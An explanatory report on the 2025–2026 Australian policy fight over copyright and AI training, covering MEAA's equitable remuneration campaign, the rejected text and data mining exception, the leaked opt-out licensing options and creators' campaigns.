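Under section 35 of the Copyright Act 1968, the newspaper's proprietor owns most of the copyright in articles that staff journalists write for it. The journalist keeps the rights to reproduce the article in a book and to photocopy it from the printed edition, but AI developers copying a digital archive need neither right. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the proprietor decides whether to license the articles and receives the whole $1 million, while the journalist gets her ordinary salary. She could seek a share through her employment contract or a union agreement.

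A freelancer is in a better legal position because she owns the copyright in her articles unless she has signed it away, but she may have little power to refuse a contract that takes it. Freelancers make up a third of MEAA's media section, and 67% of the more than 500 freelancers it surveyed earned less than $40,000 a year from the industry, according to MEAA's *News Media Bargaining Incentive Consultation on Revenue Distribution* (2026).

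Under a levy, the AI company pays the government, and Parliament decides where the money goes. The proposed levy for news would distribute money to publishers according to how many journalists they employ. The reporter would again not be paid directly, but her employer would have a financial reason to keep her. MEAA supported this link to jobs because publishers might otherwise spend the money on "executive bonuses or shareholder returns".

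Parliament could also pay creators directly. The Strategist suggested a fund modelled on Australia's Public Lending Right, which compensates authors and publishers for sales they lose when libraries lend their books. The reporter might be paid from such a fund if the rules covered staff journalists who do not own their articles.

Equitable remuneration would give the reporter a legal right to part of the licence money even though the newspaper owns the copyright. MEAA has not proposed a rate, but if the law reserved 20% for journalists and divided it equally, each of the 100 would get $2,000 a year. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the photographer, the subeditor and former staff had a claim.

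### MEAA's campaign for equitable remuneration

MEAA launched its bid for this right on 5 May 2026 as part of a campaign called "Pay Up" (McNamara, 2026, *Urgent calls from creatives for AI protection under copyright*). Madeley presented it as a way to close "loopholes that allow income to be contracted away". Workers would be unable to give up the right, so an employer couldn't make them sign it over as a condition of getting the job.

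The idea comes mainly from recorded music. MEAA traced it to Article 15 of the 1996 WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty, which provides for payment when someone broadcasts a commercial recording or plays it in public. MEAA said the right covers backing singers and other performers who are not the featured artist, and that record companies cannot deduct advances from these payments.

The treaty protects performers less than this suggests. Article 15 gives the payment to performers and record producers together, lets countries opt out, and leaves it to national law whether performers can sign the right away. In Britain, a performer can transfer the right only to a collecting society. One such society, PPL, charges broadcasters and venues for recorded music and normally splits the money equally between performers and the recordings' owners. The British right does not cover on-demand streaming.

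MEAA therefore asked the government to go well beyond this model by adopting Article 15 and extending it to AI licensing, streaming and other kinds of creative work. Broadcasters know which songs they play, so a collecting society can work out whom to pay. An AI developer may train on millions of articles and has no comparable record of how much each one contributed to an answer. A simple formula could avoid this problem, but it would base payment on a work's inclusion in the archive, not its influence on the AI model.

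MEAA said that equitable remuneration, together with licensing, watermarking and tracking, could raise creators' incomes by "tens of thousands a year", but its launch statement did not include a calculation. In the newspaper example, paying each journalist even $20,000 would cost $2 million, twice the value of the licence. Musicians who are often played on the radio might gain much more, but mostly from broadcasting rather than AI.

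The campaign had some political success. McNamara (2026), in *MEAA progresses 2 arts sector campaigns*, reported that Labor's national conference endorsed a resolution that workers and creators should have a say in how the benefits of AI training are shared and "a seat at the table where deals are done". In its petition *Fair Pay for Creative Work*, MEAA later said that the party had adopted "the principles of Equitable Remuneration". If that claim rests on the resolutions McNamara quoted, it is a generous reading, because they mention neither equitable remuneration nor a right that workers cannot sign away. A say in how the benefits are shared could mean only consultation.

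Technology, commercial and economic bodies objected that inalienable payment rights would break existing business models or drive innovation elsewhere, according to McNamara, who did not name them. Rights holders had said more about compulsory licensing, which differs from a payment right because a publisher could still be free to refuse an AI company, but have to share the money whenever it agreed. ARIA's argument that owners must control the price therefore does not fully answer MEAA.

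Rights holders have a financial reason to resist a share for workers. If the share comes out of the existing fee, publishers and labels lose income. If the AI company pays it on top, licences become more expensive and some developers may not buy them. Employers could also offer lower wages or smaller initial fees because they expect workers to receive money later, and a ban on waiving the right would not prevent that.

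Equitable remuneration also does little for a journalist if the AI company never takes a licence. MEAA recognised this, and its first recommendation was that the government ensure technology companies license their training material. Madeley's members therefore still needed copyright owners to win the argument that AI companies need permission, even if the two groups would later have to argue over the money.

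## The government's refusal in October 2025 and the opt-out proposals of 2026

When the Productivity Commission raised the exception in August 2025, the government said it had "no plans" to weaken copyright protections for AI, which left it free to do so later. On 26 October, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland went further in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, saying the government was "ruling out" a TDM exception and would not include one in its consultation on updating copyright law.

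Rowland's description of the rejected proposal became important in 2026. She said it would let AI developers use Australian works "for free and without permission", a description that would not fit a scheme in which developers paid but did not seek permission. In the same statement, she said the government would examine whether to create "a new paid collective licensing framework under the Copyright Act".

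The decision left the law unchanged. It gave creators a public commitment that the government would not remove the need for permission, at least not through a TDM exception.

### The Copyright and AI Reference Group

Rowland referred the remaining questions to the Copyright and AI Reference Group (CAIRG), through which the Attorney-General's Department consults the creative and technology sectors. Her predecessor, Mark Dreyfus, announced the group in December 2023, after that year's ministerial roundtables on copyright. The department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* lists about 80 organisations and individuals that have taken part or expressed interest, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, News Corp and MEAA. The group informs the department's advice but does not make decisions.

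MEAA does not sit on the 20-member steering committee, which tests ideas and refines questions before the department takes them to everyone else. ARIA, APRA AMCOS, the Copyright Agency and Screenrights have seats, as do the Tech Council and the Business Council. The ACTU is on neither list. In August, copyright owners had complained that the unions were negotiating without them. In CAIRG, the owners had the better position, with seats on the steering committee that the unions lacked.

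CAIRG met on 28 October to discuss the three matters Rowland had given it. The first was licensing. The consultation paper that followed, which the law firm Thomson Geer (2025) called "a major policy document", included three models:

- Under voluntary licensing, the existing arrangement, each owner can refuse.
- Under a statutory licence, the law permits the use and the developer has to pay for it.
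- Under extended collective licensing, a deal with a collecting society also covers owners who never joined it, usually with a right to withdraw.

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), a technology industry body, supported voluntary licensing. Its submission said that compulsory licensing and extended collective licensing risked disrupting a developing market and deterring investment (AIIA, 2025). ARIA also opposed compulsory licensing. Screenrights disagreed with both bodies and supported extended collective licensing, which it thought would give smaller copyright holders better access to licensing. Collecting societies such as Screenrights would run the scheme, so it had an institutional interest, but it also said it had surveyed its members first.

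Second, the AIIA wanted formal guidance confirming that copyright protects works people make with AI if a human contributed enough of the authorship.

The third was a possible small claims forum for copyright disputes. Rowland described it as a cheaper way to enforce existing rights in lower-value cases, which is similar to what the screen guilds had asked for. However, the department said the work concerned infringement "in relation to AI outputs". A forum limited to outputs could help an illustrator whose picture an AI system had reproduced, but it would not help a writer who objected only to the use of her books for training.

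### Madeley's response

In MEAA's response on 27 October, reported by South Asia Times, Madeley called the decision "a major win" and "an essential first step". She said the union would keep campaigning for full compensation and, "crucially, to deal with AI job losses and work displacement". MEAA also asked for dedicated legislation and for guaranteed worker protections in any licensing scheme.

MEAA reasonably called these things missing. Rowland had said that creators should be compensated, but not how, and none of CAIRG's three new priorities concerned jobs. But MEAA gave the government too much credit when it welcomed its "commitment to greater transparency and licensing arrangements". Rowland did not mention transparency in her statement, and she promised only to examine the options for licensing. CAIRG had discussed transparency in 2024 and early 2025, but it was not one of the new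 priorities.

### From the final report to the Prime Minister's promise

The Productivity Commission's final report, published in December 2025, did not recommend a TDM exception. It advised the government to monitor AI and copyright for three years before deciding whether the law needed a review. The government was consulting on new rules within nine months of the report.

At first the government repeated its refusal. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it said that it had "provided certainty" by ruling out the exception (quoted in Global Voices, 2026). It used almost the same words in its reply to a Senate inquiry (Copyright Agency, *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry*, 2026).

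In May, *Australian creator groups send clear message to government* (AIR, 2026), from the independent record labels' association, referred to reports that the government was willing to reopen copyright law in negotiations with AI companies over major investments. According to *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026), by July these companies were offering tens of billions of dollars in data-centre investment in exchange for the right to train on Australian work, and the proposal had split the Labor Party. Stanciuc named Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as one of the companies. FBC News reported that Anthropic had sought clarification of the copyright rules but reportedly not an exemption. The two reports may describe the same request, since a company can ask for clarity in the hope of getting a looser rule.

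Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to settle the matter in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. He said that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI "without the artist's control", including control of "the price and value of their work", and added, "Anything less, is theft," according to the Copyright Agency (2026). Madeley had by then been calling unlicensed training theft for two years.

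Copyright owners took this as support for a market in which they could refuse permission. Annabelle Herd of ARIA (2026) said that artists would decide the value of their work, "not the Government and not a technology company". But Albanese had promised "control", which is vaguer than permission. An opt-out scheme also gives owners some control, because they can withdraw works that were included without their consent. The University of Sydney (2026) reported that he also wanted "global firms developing AI here". Some of those firms wanted copyright law changed first.

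### "AI on Australian Terms"

On 15 September, independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government consultation document called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options in it.

Under the first option, an AI company that had made "enough" financial deals with rights companies could legally train on any other Australian material that the owner had not protected. The report does not say how many deals would be enough, or whether owners without a deal would receive anything.

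Under the second option, AI companies would make deals with rights holder organisations and collecting societies. Each deal would cover a kind of content, such as music or text, including works by people in the same industry who did not belong to the organisation. This resembles the extended collective licensing that CAIRG had discussed the previous year.

Under both options, creators who wanted to keep their work out would have to "digitally protect" it. This could mean adding an instruction to a website telling automated programs not to copy the work, putting a marker inside a file, or using a paywall. The website instruction costs little but works only if the AI company obeys it. A paywall is harder to ignore, but it also keeps out readers.

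For example, a writer might own the copyright in her short stories, belong to no collecting society, and have published the stories on her own website and in an online magazine. Under the first option, a company that had signed agreements with enough publishers and record labels could train on her stories without contacting her. Under the second, a collecting society for writers would license them on her behalf, and she could presumably claim a share of the fee if she knew about it. To keep her stories out of either scheme, she would have to protect the copies on her website and persuade the magazine to protect its copies. She could do little about copies that other people had posted elsewhere, unless the law let her register an objection that applied to every copy.

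| | Fair dealing exception raised in 2025 | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI company must do | Copy only in ways that are fair | Make deals with "enough" rights companies | Make deals with rights organisations and collecting societies |
| Payment to owners with no deal of their own | None | Not specified | Presumably through the collecting society |
| How owners keep work out | Sue, and argue that the use was unfair | Digitally protect it | Digitally protect it |

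Madeley's members who own no copyright would have even less say. For them, the options would mainly affect how much money their employers received.

### The rejected exception under another name?

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on" and said this was precisely what the government had ruled out. Pocock said the plan "flips the protection on copyright", since owners would have to act to keep a right they now have automatically. He accused the government of saying one thing in public and proposing another in consultation. Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' arts spokesperson, said the government appeared to be "secretly consulting on how to appease big tech companies".

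The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation. That fairly answers the claim that it had already decided, but does little to answer Cash's objection to the kind of control being offered.

Cash's description fits the first option well. That option would let companies copy the work of every owner outside the deals without permission, as a TDM exception does. The European Union's rule is also an exception with an opt-out. In July, an academic writing for Pursuit had described a policy option of this kind as "a broad text and data mining exception, but with an opt-out". The government could say that Rowland had ruled out only free use and that this scheme involved payment, but that defence works for the first option only if the owners outside the deals are paid as well.

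The second option is harder to call a secret reversal of the October decision. A collecting society would negotiate a price, and members and non-members could in principle both receive the money. The government had also openly put collective licensing on CAIRG's agenda on the day it rejected the exception, and Screenrights supported the extended form. However, the society would still license non-members' work without asking them.

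Both options are harder to reconcile with what Albanese said in July. If control of "price and value" means that artists decide what to charge, neither option provides it. Under the first, an owner outside the deals would not negotiate a price at all. Under the second, the society would set the price, and a non-member could only accept it or withdraw.

Musicians had raised a further objection to opt-outs at a Senate hearing in October 2025. Holly Rankin, who performs as Jack River, told senators that an opt-out was "pitting individuals" against "global, billion-dollar companies". She also argued that some companies had already ignored copyright holders' requests, Startup Daily reported. An opt-out does little for copyright owners unless they can discover that a company ignored it, so it depends on the disclosure of training data that MEAA had long demanded.

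### The AI companies' case

Mediaweek's *OpenAI's Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted copyright law changed before it would consider training models in Australia. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss local training while the "gating problem" of copyright remained.

The practical argument for an opt-out is reasonable. A developer that copies millions of web pages cannot write to every owner, but its software can check each page for a standard signal. Training would then be feasible without a separate contract for each page, and owners with strong objections could still refuse. However, owners who had never heard of the scheme would count as having agreed.

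The investment argument remained doubtful, because copyright law evidently did not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from agreeing to use data centres in Australia, though it may well decide whether they train models there. Information Age reported that Anthropic had just signed its first Australian data-centre deal, to lease part of a proposed $32 billion hub in Queensland that still needed council approval. The company was expected to run Claude there but, unless the law changed, not to train it. OpenAI had signed up for a large Australian data centre the year before.

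Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, said that investment conditional on a country rewriting its property law "is not investment". He wanted the companies to train in Australia under licence, and told them, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." That offer is workable for music, where a few bodies control many of the rights, but less so for the open web, where most rights holders belong to no such body.

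Foreign creators also had an interest, since an Australian rule could cover their works. The Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) warned American writers in October that Australia planned a law letting companies train on their books without a licence. The warning did not distinguish between the options, the second of which would have a collecting society issue a licence. In Britain, the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) reported that all 23 of its members had signed a letter urging Australia not to adopt an opt-out. The members had recently faced a similar plan at home, which Paul McCartney and Elton John fought before the government dropped it, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

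### Did MEAA once ask for an opt-out?

MEAA also criticised ministers for meeting senior executives of OpenAI and Anthropic days after the leak, according to *Opt in to opt out?*, an article contributed to VicNews on 2 October 2026.

The union may itself have once asked for something like the opt-out that the government was now offering. Global Voices reported that when MEAA appeared before a Senate committee in July 2024, it asked the government to give "users the power to opt-out" of having their work used for AI training.

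In its statement from the time of that hearing, MEAA contradicted this, or at least asked for much more. MEAA (2024) said its members would urge Parliament to give creators a legal right to consent to AI training on their work and to be paid for it. The statement does not mention an opt-out, and a right to consent would require companies to ask creators first.

One possible explanation is that the opt-out demand concerned social media. "Users" is an odd word for novelists or actors, but it fits people who post on Facebook and Instagram. On its campaign page, *Stop AI Theft*, MEAA complains that Meta can train AI on users' public posts without consent or compensation. An opt-out would have been an improvement for people who had no say. This is a guess, and MEAA may have asked for both.

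There is little sign that MEAA changed its position to oppose the government in 2026. It had asked for consent in 2024, and it again called for "legally enforceable rights to consent and compensation" when it responded to the October 2025 decision. At most, it stopped presenting an opt-out as a useful minimum.

The second option might still have had some appeal for MEAA. The union cared more about guaranteed payment than about protecting publishers' freedom to bargain, and its equitable remuneration proposal of May 2026 would need someone to collect and distribute the money. But as Information Age described them, neither option reserved a share for workers who did not own the copyright.

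### "Not AI's to Take"

On 18 November 2026, a coalition launched "Not AI's to Take", a campaign to stop the government from weakening copyright for AI companies. It demanded "Permission first and agreed payment", which would exclude both options. O'Sullivan counted 36 supporting organisations, from the pay-television company Foxtel to the National Association for the Visual Arts. Screen Producers Australia also backed the campaign, according to C21Media's *SPA backs campaign to protect Australian creativity from unauthorised AI*.

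It is unclear whether MEAA is one of the 36. The campaign's home page has statements from Herd, Ormston, the head of Free TV and several authors and musicians, but none from Madeley. One of the musicians, former Labor arts minister Peter Garrett, called the government's plans "theft, plain and simple", a phrase Madeley had used since 2024.

MEAA agrees with the campaign about permission but would have a reason not to align with it fully, because the campaign wants a firm commitment to existing copyright law, whereas Madeley wants Parliament to add equitable remuneration to that law. The campaign describes the exception as "one proposal" that the government has ruled out, and it warns about "further decisions". This account is more careful than Cash's claim that the two proposals were the same.

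### A committee report and a possible class action

Parliament's joint select committee on artificial intelligence tabled its final report on 24 November. In Recommendation 31, it said that creators and copyright owners should have an "easier and fairer" way to collect payment from companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. Bansal (2026) points out in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the committee did not explain how payment would work, and that it wanted both stronger copyright and an Australia that attracts AI investment. The recommendation also covers only training in Australia, so it would not apply to the overseas copying that Madeley had complained about from the beginning.

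Four days earlier, the law firm Shine Lawyers had opened an investigation into a possible class action against AI developers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal sees a conflict between the two approaches, because a payment scheme would let developers train on works if they pay, while plaintiffs in a class action would argue that the training should not have happened without consent. A class action would also be harder because these companies trained their main models outside Australia, where the Copyright Act does not apply.

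The government had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. Bansal reported on 7 December that it was still consulting and that draft legislation was expected in early 2027.
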